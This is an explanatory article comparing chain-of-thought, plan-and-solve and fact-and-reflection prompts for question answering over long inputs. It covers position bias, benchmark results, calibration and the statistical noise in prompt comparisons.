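# Chain-of-thought, plan-and-solve and fact-and-reflection prompts for question answering over long contexts

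## Answering questions over long inputs, and what a prompt can change

In long-context question answering, a language model receives a question and a text of tens of thousands of tokens in a single input, and answers the question from the text. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-page novel is over 100,000 tokens. The text may be a novel, a contract, a batch of search results or the record of a long conversation.

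A prompt scaffold is an instruction that tells the model what to write before its final answer, without changing the model itself. Researchers have tried three on long inputs. The step-by-step prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning, the plan-and-solve prompt tells it to make a plan and then carry it out, and the fact-and-reflection prompt tells it to list the relevant information before reasoning. Whether a scaffold helps depends on how the model fails without it.

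### The length a model accepts and the length it uses well

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. *You don't need long context* (2026) says that frontier models usually have windows of about 256,000 tokens or more, and the largest are several times that. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a window of 1 million tokens.

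These numbers are limits on how much text a model accepts, and they don't measure how well it uses that text. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Models' scores over the whole range were on average 24.3% lower than their scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The loss varied widely, with 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode. Part of the loss arose because the test software cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window, so the average reflects both poor use of the text and text the model never received.

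Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Taught Agentic Long-Context Understanding*, ran a cleaner test on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They gave the model questions with the passages needed to answer them, then lengthened the input with irrelevant filler. Accuracy fell steeply as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, ending at 40%.

Usable length depends on the task as well as the model. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a retrieval test with eight hidden items in inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The best models now find planted items almost without error at lengths that models could not handle a few years ago. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*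 (2026), several frontier models of early 2026 did well on the basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but all their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder. Those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the current leading models may well do better.

### Three kinds of question, and three ways to get one wrong

A 60,000-token file might hold ten years of a town council's minutes. "What did the new bridge cost?" is a single-fact question, because one passage answers it. "In which city was the engineer of the new bridge born?" is a multi-hop question, because the model has to combine a passage that names the engineer with another, perhaps a welcome speech from years earlier, that gives the birthplace. "At how many meetings did the council lack a quorum?" is a whole-document question, because the answer depends on every meeting.

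To answer the question about the engineer, a model must first find the evidence, meaning the passages that support the answer. Researchers call this step in-context retrieval because the model finds the passages in its own input, without a search engine. The model must next combine the evidence, then state the answer in the form that the reader or scoring program expects.

A model can fail at any of these while managing the others. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse when it answered without extended reasoning. In 27.7% of them, the model cited supporting documents but failed to find the most relevant one. In 38.4%, it failed to combine documents that conflicted, leaving the conflict unreconciled. In the remaining third, the cause was unclear.

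Problems with answer extraction and output length are easy to overlook because they look like a lack of knowledge. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B outputs on 1,319 school mathematics problems with three different rules for extracting the answer, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The output limit mattered just as much. The model scored 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024, because the shorter limit cut most solutions off before the answer. These problems were short, but the same concern applies directly to scaffolds, since they all make the output longer and a tight limit will make any of them look useless.

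### Why evidence in the middle is often used less well

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration that a model's ability to find an answer depends on where it appears in the input. They took 2,655 real search queries and paired each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system had ranked the others as relevant. They then moved the passage with the answer from the start of the input to the end and measured accuracy at each position. Accuracy was high when the passage was near either end and low when it was in between. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop exceeded 20 percentage points, and its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it reached with no passages. When given only the passage with the answer, it reached 88.3%.

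In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested multi-hop questions by placing two to four evidence passages among 20 documents. Models generally did better when the evidence passages were adjacent than when other documents separated them, so the distance between the facts matters as well as their distance from the edges of the input.

The position of information in the input matters less in current models than the phrase "lost in the middle" suggests, at least on short inputs. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test with newer models and still found the U-shaped pattern, but in English the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, against 6.8 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. Part of the improvement may be due to their filling the input with randomly chosen documents, whereas Liu and colleagues used documents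 that were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. A 20-document test is also weak evidence about inputs of 100,000 tokens. *HELMET* (2024) tested the models of its day on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They did best when the relevant information was at the end, and on long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

The position of the question also matters, and newer models still fail badly in some conditions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a whole mathematics problem among others that were already solved. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Three of the four newest models stayed within 6 points under the same conditions, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding problems were unsolved. In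 the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers from the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, so the models could evidently do the arithmetic but had answered the wrong question.

Part of the cause lies in the architecture. Language models of this kind are transformers: stacks of layers in which the representation of each token takes in information from the tokens before it, never from those after. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out what follows in an untrained network, where each token simply averages over everything up to and including itself. After one layer, every position has the same influence on the last token. After two, early tokens have more, since they reach the last token directly and also by way of every token in between. For *H* layers, the influence of a token at relative position *x* (0 at the start of the text, 1 at the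 end) is

ρ(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!

With two layers, this comes to 4.6 at one hundredth of the way in, 0.7 at the halfway point and zero at the end. The last token still has a direct route to the output through a further component, the residual connection, which carries a token's own representation past each layer unmixed. Tokens in the middle have neither the many paths of the early ones nor that direct route.

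Chowdhury measured the predicted U in an untrained 24-layer network and found that it persisted after training. This result concerns influence, not accuracy, and Chowdhury does not claim that training can never overcome the bias. In rival explanations, the bias comes from how models encode position or from attention patterns they learn. None of these explanations yields one curve for all cases. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research in which some models favour the start and others the end, and the pattern changes with input length and task.

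### Why writing something down first can help

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. This is the general reason to expect a scaffold to have any effect.

If the model copies the engineer's name and the sentence about the birthplace into its response, both facts then sit side by side at the very end of the input, a few dozen tokens from the answer. That is the best position on nearly every curve above, and it closes the gap between passages that Baker and colleagues found harmful. Zhang and colleagues provide indirect support with an experiment in which they left the problem in the middle of the input and put a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested recovered fully, and the other two stayed 10 and 12 points short. The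 support is indirect because the experimenters made the copy themselves and copied the problem, whereas a model making its own copy must first find the right passage.

Writing out an intermediate result also stores it for later steps. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. To give the birthplace as the first word of its response, it has to identify the engineer and look up the city within those layers. If it writes the engineer's name first, it doesn't have to work out the name again and only has to look up the city.

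The same mechanism carries errors forward. If the model writes down a wrong name, that name becomes input to everything it writes afterwards, and a passage it overlooked will be missing from its notes. For a question about the whole document, the notes may have to be nearly as long as the minutes. Copying also leaves the full text in the input, and a longer input lowers accuracy even when the model has found the evidence.

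### The test sets

Most of the experiments use HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three collections of multi-hop questions over Wikipedia passages. MuSiQue's questions require combining up to four facts. Researchers often use the versions in LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks in English and Chinese that places the evidence among other documents. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens in 200 items of each in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve in Long-context Reasoning*. The numbers of hops come from Baker and colleagues.

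| Test set | Hops | Average input (tokens) | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 12,779 | 16,322 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2 or 4 | 7,096 | 16,319 |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 15,542 | 16,335 |

These inputs are short compared with a million-token window, so results on them are stronger evidence about multi-hop questions than about very long inputs.

LongBench v2 is a different and much harder test, with 503 four-way multiple-choice questions on realistic material, including documents, dialogues and code. Its texts range from 8,000 to 2 million words. HELMET is a broad suite that tests models at set lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Zhuang and colleagues point out that its question sets change with length in two ways. For HotpotQA and three other sets, a longer input contains more filler, so the task only gets harder. For questions on novels and other long narratives, a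 shorter input is a truncated text that may lack the evidence, and scores can rise with length for that reason alone.

RULER and BABILong are synthetic benchmarks. RULER generates retrieval, variable-tracking and counting-style aggregation tasks at any chosen length. Huang and colleagues found its aggregation tasks so easy that they did not distinguish between frontier models. BABILong scatters the facts needed to answer a reasoning question through long, distracting text.

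### Two baselines

The experiments do not all measure gains against the same baseline prompt. The default prompt contains only the long text and the question, so a model is free to write a few lines of reasoning unasked, and many do. The direct-answer prompt discourages this by adding an instruction to answer at once. Li, Yang and colleagues used the sentence "Let's answer the question directly."

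Scores for the default and direct-answer prompts can differ widely. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2WikiMultihopQA, Li, Yang and colleagues measured 66.0% for the default prompt and 55.0% for the direct-answer prompt, so any scaffold's gain would look 11 points larger if measured against the latter. The gap was 6.5 points on HotpotQA and 4.5 on MuSiQue. With the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, it shrank to 3 points or less, and on HotpotQA the direct-answer prompt scored 1.5 points higher.

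Their scoring rule, substring match, counts an output as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. This avoids the failures of form that Verma measured, since the wording around the answer doesn't matter. But a longer output has more chances to contain the reference answer. For example, a response that names both candidate cities and then settles on the wrong one still scores as correct.

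## The three prompts and where they came from

The prompts that Li, Yang and colleagues used on long inputs all put the long text first, then the question, then a scaffold of a sentence or two. In the step-by-step prompt, the scaffold is only "Let's think step by step."

The plan-and-solve prompt opens with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve it." Its second sentence tells the model to carry out the plan and "solve the problem step-by-step." The fact-and-reflection prompt opens with "Let's first identify the relevant information from the long context and list it." It then calls for "step-by-step reasoning based on that information" and, finally, the answer.

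All three prompts call for step-by-step reasoning, and plan-and-solve and fact-and-reflection each add a stage before it. Only the fact-and-reflection prompt refers to the long text. Researchers first wrote the other two for short problems, many of them arithmetic, so they would suit a riddle or a sum just as well.

### One question under all three prompts

Take the town council's minutes again, 60,000 tokens covering 2012 to 2021, and the question "In which city was the engineer of the new bridge born?" Suppose the council appointed Helen Ostrow engineer of the new bridge in March 2021. About 40,000 tokens earlier, in a welcome speech in June 2014, the mayor mentioned that Ostrow was born in Cork and trained in Leeds. A third passage, from 2019, is about Daniel Voss, an engineer born in Hull who inspected the old bridge.

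With the step-by-step prompt, a model that gets the question right might write:

> In March 2021 the council appointed Helen Ostrow as engineer of the new bridge. According to the mayor's speech of June 2014, Ostrow was born in Cork. The answer is Cork.

With the plan-and-solve prompt:

> Plan: (1) find the engineer of the new bridge; (2) find where that person was born. Step 1: the minutes for March 2021 name Helen Ostrow. Step 2: the speech of June 2014 gives her birthplace as Cork. The answer is Cork.

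With the fact-and-reflection prompt:

> Relevant information: Helen Ostrow became engineer of the new bridge in March 2021. Daniel Voss, an engineer born in Hull, inspected the old bridge in 2019. Helen Ostrow was born in Cork and trained in Leeds. Reasoning: the question concerns the new bridge, so the engineer is Ostrow, not Voss. Ostrow was born in Cork. The answer is Cork.

The three responses are similar, and real ones probably are too. Li, Yang and colleagues read their models' outputs and saw the models break multi-hop questions into simpler parts and answer each part from the text. The outputs are also fairly short. With the plan-and-solve prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote an average of 289 tokens across five test sets with average input lengths of roughly 5,000 to 15,500 tokens.

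The prompts differ in when the model has to find each passage. Under the step-by-step prompt, it looks for the birthplace after writing Ostrow's name. Under plan-and-solve, it writes down both sub-questions before taking anything from the file. That should stop it from skipping a hop, but the plan contains no evidence, so if the model wrongly picks Voss in step 1, it will carry out step 2 as planned and answer Hull.

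The fact-and-reflection prompt is awkward for multi-hop questions because the model must decide what is relevant before it has done any reasoning. The 2014 speech doesn't mention a bridge, so it matters only to a reader who already knows who the engineer is. A model that lists the appointment first can then look for Ostrow's name, but one that works through the file from the beginning reaches the speech first and may well skip it. The list does put Ostrow and Voss side by side, so the model can compare them before choosing.

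### Step-by-step: from worked examples to one sentence

Researchers had trained models to write out intermediate steps since at least 2017. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got the same behaviour without any training by placing eight mathematics problems with written-out solutions before the question. The model then wrote out its own steps in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

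The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold has since fallen, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model now benefits from the same kind of prompt. The gain was also tiny or negative on problems that took a single step, a limit that may have lasted better.

Wei and colleagues also ran three controls that bear on why writing out the reasoning helps. In the first, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. Accuracy stayed at the baseline, so extra tokens alone didn't help. In the second, the model gave its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy again stayed at the baseline, which is evidence against the idea that the prompt only helps the model recall relevant knowledge. In the third, the model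 wrote only the equation, which helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K. These results fit the previous section's account that the model benefits from useful content it writes before the answer. But the problems were only a few sentences long, and the model didn't have to search for anything.

Worked examples would suit long inputs poorly, because eight of them, each with its own 60,000-token file, would add 480,000 tokens to the prompt. The version of chain-of-thought prompting that spread to long-context work came from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which dropped the examples and started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." The phrase raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems.

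Their method called the model twice. The first call produced the reasoning. The second fed that reasoning back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would give a bare answer that a program could score. Li, Yang and colleagues did not need the second call because substring match searches the whole output for the answer.

The exact wording made a large difference. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith:

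| Sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| No added sentence | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

Sentences that encouraged reasoning all beat the baseline, but their scores differed by as much as 33 points. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Still, Li, Yang and colleagues tested one wording of each scaffold, so a gap of a few points between two scaffolds could come from the phrasing rather than the method.

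The prompt did much less for questions that depend on facts. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", that a model can answer only by working out which facts it needs and combining them. Of the tasks in these early experiments, it is the closest to multi-hop question answering, though it gives the model no text to read. Kojima and colleagues first measured a rise from 12.7% to 54.8% with the step-by-step prompt. When they used the phrase "The answer is" to draw out the final answer, the baseline rose to 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt scored 52.3%, so the whole gain had come from the format of the answer. Wei and colleagues had more success with worked examples and a larger model, PaLM 540B, which reached 75.6% against an earlier record of 69.4%.

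Kojima and colleagues noticed two problems that matter for later experiments. The model sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning, and changed to a wrong one. When a multiple-choice question was hard to narrow down to one option, the model often gave several. Substring match would count either kind of response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

### Plan-and-solve: a remedy for missing steps

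In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the step-by-step prompt on 100 GSM8K problems with text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, and sorted the 46 wrong answers by cause. The model had misunderstood the problem or reasoned incoherently in 27, left out a step in 12, and miscalculated in 7. To address the missing steps, the researchers had the model write a plan first, on the theory that a model is less likely to skip a subtask it has already written down.

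The plan-and-solve paper also gives a more detailed prompt, PS+, which tells the model to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" before planning, to calculate intermediate results, and to take care over arithmetic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of arithmetic problems, then the errors on the 100 GSM8K problems.

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Wrong answers | Misunderstanding | Missing step | Miscalculation |
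|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 70.4% | 46 | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| Plan-and-solve | 72.9% | 43 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| PS+ | 76.7% | 39 | 27 | 7 | 5 |

The plain plan-and-solve prompt gained 2.5 points and removed two of the 12 missing-step errors, a reduction small enough to be chance. The model did follow the instruction, as 90 of the 100 outputs the researchers checked contained a plan. Most of the improvement came with the PS+ wording, but Li, Yang and colleagues used the plain prompt for their long inputs.

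The reported results also somewhat favor PS+, because on most test sets Wang and colleagues tried several wordings and put the best one in their main results, whereas the step-by-step prompt had a single fixed wording. The wording mattered a great deal on a task that involves tracking a coin through a series of flips, where their six planning prompts scored from 70.6% to 99.6%. The step-by-step prompt scored 96.8%.

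Neither prompt reduced misunderstandings, the largest group of errors, and Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation. This is discouraging for long inputs, where choosing the wrong bridge or the wrong engineer is a similar mistake. Missing steps are more hopeful, because a model that stops at the engineer's name has skipped a hop.

The problems were also very short, with averages of 27 to 52 words in the six arithmetic sets. In another test, the model extracted the variables and numbers first and then solved the problem without a plan. This is the closest that the study comes to the fact-and-reflection prompt, and it did no better than the step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy was 50.5% against 56.4% on GSM8K, and 69.5% against 69.9% on SVAMP, a simpler set. But copying the numbers out of a 47-word problem saves the model no searching, so the result is weak evidence about whether listing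 facts first helps with a 60,000-token file.

On StrategyQA, two prompts that asked only for a plan scored 61.5% and 63.0%, slightly below the step-by-step prompt's 63.8%. The wording that scored higher, at 65.4%, included the instruction to "first prepare relevant information and make a plan." One of the questions was whether the country that won the most gold medals at the 1976 Olympics still exists. Under "relevant information", the model wrote that the country was the Soviet Union, then made a plan and answered no. It had listed facts before reasoning about a two-hop question, a year before this approach was named fact-and-reflection. The model recalled the facts from memory, as in the original fact-and-reflection study.

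### Fact-and-reflection: a prompt for better confidence

In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to make a model's confidence match how often it is right, rather than to get more answers right. They started from research on human overconfidence, which suggests that people anchor on the first fact that comes to mind, and that recalling several facts before reasoning reduces the effect.

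Fact-and-reflection uses four prompts in a row, and the model sees its earlier outputs each time. In one example, the question is what language Jamaicans speak. The model first lists the facts it needs, such as that Jamaicans typically speak English and that Jamaican Creole is also common. It then names sources for those facts, in this case two web addresses. Next it reasons from the facts, which is the "reflection", and finally it chooses an answer. The model is given no document at any stage, so both the facts and the sources come from its memory, and the sources may be wrong.

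The property that Zhao and colleagues wanted to improve is called calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a simple case: of 100 predictions that a model makes with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, so that answers with similar confidence fall together. The expected calibration error is

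ECE = Σ<sub>*m*=1…*M*</sub> (|*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| / *n*) · |acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>)|

Here |*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) is the share that are correct, and conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The first bin's accuracy is 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and the second bin's accuracy equals its confidence. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 on the percentage scale that Zhao and colleagues use. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), this is still the calibration measure that scientific publications usually report.

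A model can have a low expected calibration error and still often be wrong. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and always reports a confidence of 0.5, has an error of zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on 229 questions from StrategyQA and 100 from Web Questions, a set of short factual questions. They measured the model's confidence in two ways: from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, and from the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was true. The calibration errors below are averages over the two measures.

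| Prompt | Calibration error (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (question only) | 30.3 | 60.3% |
| Step-by-step | 29.6 | 67.2% |
| Knowledge ("Generate some knowledge about the question") | 33.0 | 69.9% |
| Fact-and-reflection | 22.8 | 64.0% |

Fact-and-reflection clearly did best on calibration. The error fell from 25.5 to 13.9 when confidence was taken from token probabilities, but only from 35.1 to 31.6 with the true-or-false method. The token-probability error also fell in three open models of 13 billion parameters, for example from 19.4 to 11.1 in Vicuna.

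Accuracy is another matter. The prompt beat the bare question but came in below step-by-step. A second set of figures in the paper points the same way. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the model added a doubt to its answer, such as a remark that the evidence was insufficient, and gave the accuracy with and without such doubts. Under fact-and-reflection the model voiced a doubt in 8.8% of cases and was right in 25% of those, and it was right in 67.0% of the rest. For step-by-step the figures were 3.9%, 60.2% and 69.9%. Weighting each accuracy by its share of the answers gives

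fact-and-reflection: 0.088 × 25.0 + 0.912 × 67.0 = 63.3%

step-by-step: 0.039 × 60.2 + 0.961 × 69.9 = 69.5%

The deficit is therefore about 3 points by the table and 6 by this sum. The two figures may differ because the table weights both test sets equally and the breakdown may not. With only 329 questions and a sampling temperature high enough to add considerable randomness, a 3-point gap could easily be chance. I would not conclude that fact-and-reflection makes answers worse, but nothing here suggests that it beats plain step-by-step reasoning.

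Zhao and colleagues accept the loss as a possible "calibration tax" and suggest that the prompt makes the model too cautious. When asked whether an owl monkey would enjoy a strawberry, the model replied that the current evidence did not allow an answer, but the expected answer was yes. This caution is still useful because the model expressed doubt mainly on questions that it got wrong.

The knowledge prompt also has the model write down facts before answering, but without the sources or the separate reflection. It had the highest accuracy in the table and the worst calibration. Any support in this study for listing facts as a way to get more answers right comes from this prompt, not fact-and-reflection, though its lead of 2.7 points over step-by-step is also small enough to be noise.

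### What changed when the facts came from a document

Li, Yang and colleagues credit the long-context prompt to both Zhao and colleagues and *ALR²* (Li, Verga and colleagues, 2024), which had the model collect its facts from the input. Li, Verga and colleagues based this step on an experiment with passkeys (strings of ten random letters) hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Most of the models they tested could find a passkey however long the text was. They could also pick out the right half when one half belonged to "Alice" and the other to "Bob". Most could join the two halves in a short text, but they did much worse as the text grew. If a model can find both pieces but struggles to find and join them in one step, it makes sense to have it write the pieces down first.

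The resulting prompt keeps the original's name and outline but serves a different purpose. The model takes its facts from the document, whereas Zhao and colleagues had it recall them. It lists the facts, reasons and answers in one response instead of four, and it no longer names any sources.

Dropping the sources may hurt calibration even when the document itself is the source, because that step helped considerably in the original prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, the error was 28.4, which erased about three quarters of the improvement over the standard prompt. They also tried giving the model facts that human annotators had written for the StrategyQA questions, again with no sources. The error from token probabilities fell from 25.5 to 14.8, and to 13.6 with the reflection step. Good facts from outside can evidently make up for the missing sources, but the annotators had already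 chosen the right facts, which is the hard part with a long document.

So earlier work provides no evidence that the long-context prompt is more accurate than step-by-step reasoning, and only indirect evidence that it improves calibration. Li, Yang and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Evidence that the prompt is more accurate would have to come from experiments on long inputs.

The change of source also means that the model can fail in a new way, by listing a "fact" that the document doesn't contain. Li, Verga and colleagues report an example from Cohere's model Command-R. The question was which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed for. The program is Front Row, and the correct answer is the keyboard function keys. The first fact Command-R listed was correct, but the second was that the Siri Remote is also compatible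 with Front Row, which is not in the supporting passages. It reasoned correctly from this list and answered "Siri Remote".

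## The three prompts compared on the same questions

Two studies have tested all three prompts on long inputs, both with Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released in 2024. Li, Yang and colleagues found that each prompt raised scores on multi-hop questions by more than ten points over the default prompt, and that the three performed similarly. Zhuang and colleagues tested a wider range of questions, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They found smaller gains, and on some tasks the prompts made the answers worse.

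### Five prompts on 600 questions

Li, Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama on 200 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, using all five prompts for every question. Scores are substring-match percentages, and the last column is their average across the three test sets.

| Model | Prompt | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct-answer | 49.0 | 28.5 | 55.0 | 44.2 |
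| | Default | 55.5 | 33.0 | 66.0 | 51.5 |
| | Step-by-step | 62.5 | 50.5 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| | Fact-and-reflection | 67.0 | 49.0 | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| | Plan-and-solve | 64.0 | 49.5 | 82.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Direct-answer | 61.5 | 51.5 | 74.0 | 62.3 |
| | Default | 60.0 | 54.0 | 77.0 | 63.7 |
| | Step-by-step | 75.5 | 62.5 | 85.0 | 74.3 |
| | Fact-and-reflection | 78.0 | 62.0 | 84.0 | 74.7 |
| | Plan-and-solve | 74.0 | 68.5 | 85.5 | 76.0 |

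With any of the scaffolds, which add a sentence or two to the end of the input, the 8B model did about as well as the 70B model did with the default prompt.

The three prompts scored too closely to rank with confidence. For each model, the highest and lowest averages are 1.7 points apart, or 10 questions out of 600. Fact-and-reflection did best on HotpotQA with both models, and plan-and-solve did best on 2WikiMultihopQA with both. The best prompt may depend on the test set, but the two models answered the same questions, so an unusual batch would affect both.

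All the questions used to compare the three prompts were multi-hop, and the inputs were fairly short. The paper also uses two sets of questions about single documents, but only with the plan-and-solve prompt, so the prompts can't be compared on those.

### How large a gap has to be

A different 200 questions would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate by how much. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

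SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The interval within 1.96 standard errors of the score contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At 65% accuracy, the standard error is 3.4 points for 200 questions and 1.9 points for 600. If two prompts are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²). The gap would then have to exceed 9.3 points with 200 questions per prompt, or 5.4 points with 600, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

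Li, Yang and colleagues put the same questions to every prompt, which allows a more sensitive paired test. Some questions are easy under any prompt and some are hopeless under any prompt, and these cancel out. Only the questions on which two prompts disagree affect the comparison. If *b* questions come out right only under prompt A, and *c* only under prompt B, Miller's paired formula reduces for small gaps to

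gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with SE ≈ √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

With the 8B model, plan-and-solve got 391 questions right and step-by-step got 381, a gap of 1.7 points. Whether that lead is reliable depends on how many questions only one of the two prompts got right. If there were 100 such questions and plan-and-solve got 55 of them, the standard error would also be 1.7 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. If there were only 20 and plan-and-solve got 15, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the lead would probably be real.

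The paper reports how many questions each prompt got right, but not how many one prompt got right and another got wrong. The totals still put a lower limit on these disagreements. With the 8B model, fact-and-reflection and plan-and-solve differ by 6, 1 and 11 questions on the three test sets, so they must have disagreed on at least 18. Their overall gap of 6 questions is therefore at most 1.4 standard errors. This method rules out a significant difference in four of the six pairings of two prompts on one model. The other two compare plan-and-solve with chain-of-thought, once for each model. Plan-and-solve leads by 10 questions in both, which would be significant only if the two prompts disagreed on about 26 questions or fewer, 4% of the total. They probably disagreed on more, because the two prompts make a model write different text.

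The totals do clearly show a gain over the default prompt. The smallest gain is 64 questions, for step-by-step on the 70B model. Even if the step-by-step and default results differed on as many questions as the totals allow, that gain would be more than three standard errors.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a way to estimate the noise in a comparison when a paper reports only total scores. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the standard error of a single score. By this rule, a gap must reach about 3.8 points on 600 questions, or 6.6 on 200, to be distinguishable from chance. Two prompts on one model may agree more often than two models do, which would lower these thresholds. The largest gap between prompts on any one test set is 6.5 points, where plan-and-solve beat fact-and-reflection on MuSiQue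 with the 70B model. The table contains 18 such gaps, so it would not be surprising if chance alone brought one of them close to the threshold.

The decoding method also affects the scores. The 8B model's plan-and-solve scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. When Li, Yang and colleagues instead sampled 16 answers to each question and picked one at random, the average dropped from 65.2% to 63.7%, almost as large a difference as that between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the three prompts.

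By Wang's rule, showing that a 1.7-point gap is real would take about 3,000 questions. Collecting several answers to each question would reduce that number. In Miller's worked example, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score.

### Substring match and longer outputs

Sampling error can't explain a gain of more than ten points, but the scoring rule could explain part of it, since substring match favours longer outputs. Let *p* be the share of outputs whose final answer is right, and let *q* be the share of the other outputs that mention the reference answer anyway. The reported score is then

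score = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

If *q* were zero under the default prompt and the scaffolds did not change true accuracy, *q* would have to be 0.26 with the scaffolds to raise the 8B model from 51.5% to 64.3%, its average across the three. For the 70B model, it would have to be 0.31. Between a quarter and a third of the wrong answers would therefore have to contain the right one in passing.

A rule that marks a response correct whenever it contains the reference answer can credit wrong answers on certain questions. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA both include questions that compare two named things, such as which of two films came out first. Any reasoning about the films will name both, so a model that picks the wrong one still scores. The problem is even worse when the reference answer is "no" and the rule is applied literally, because "know" and "another" also contain "no".

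MuSiQue questions chain single facts together, which leaves less room for this kind of accident. The 8B model made its largest gains there, between 16 and 17.5 points, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The 70B model's results are less reassuring because, under fact-and-reflection, it gained 18 points on HotpotQA and 8 on MuSiQue, the pattern an inflated score would produce. Fact-and-reflection is also the prompt most likely to inflate scores, since a list of relevant facts may well contain every candidate answer.

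Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may favour longer outputs. They found that their model's outputs averaged 295 tokens after training and 289 before, a difference too small to give the training method much of an advantage. However, they don't compare output lengths across the five prompts, where the differences are likely to be much larger.
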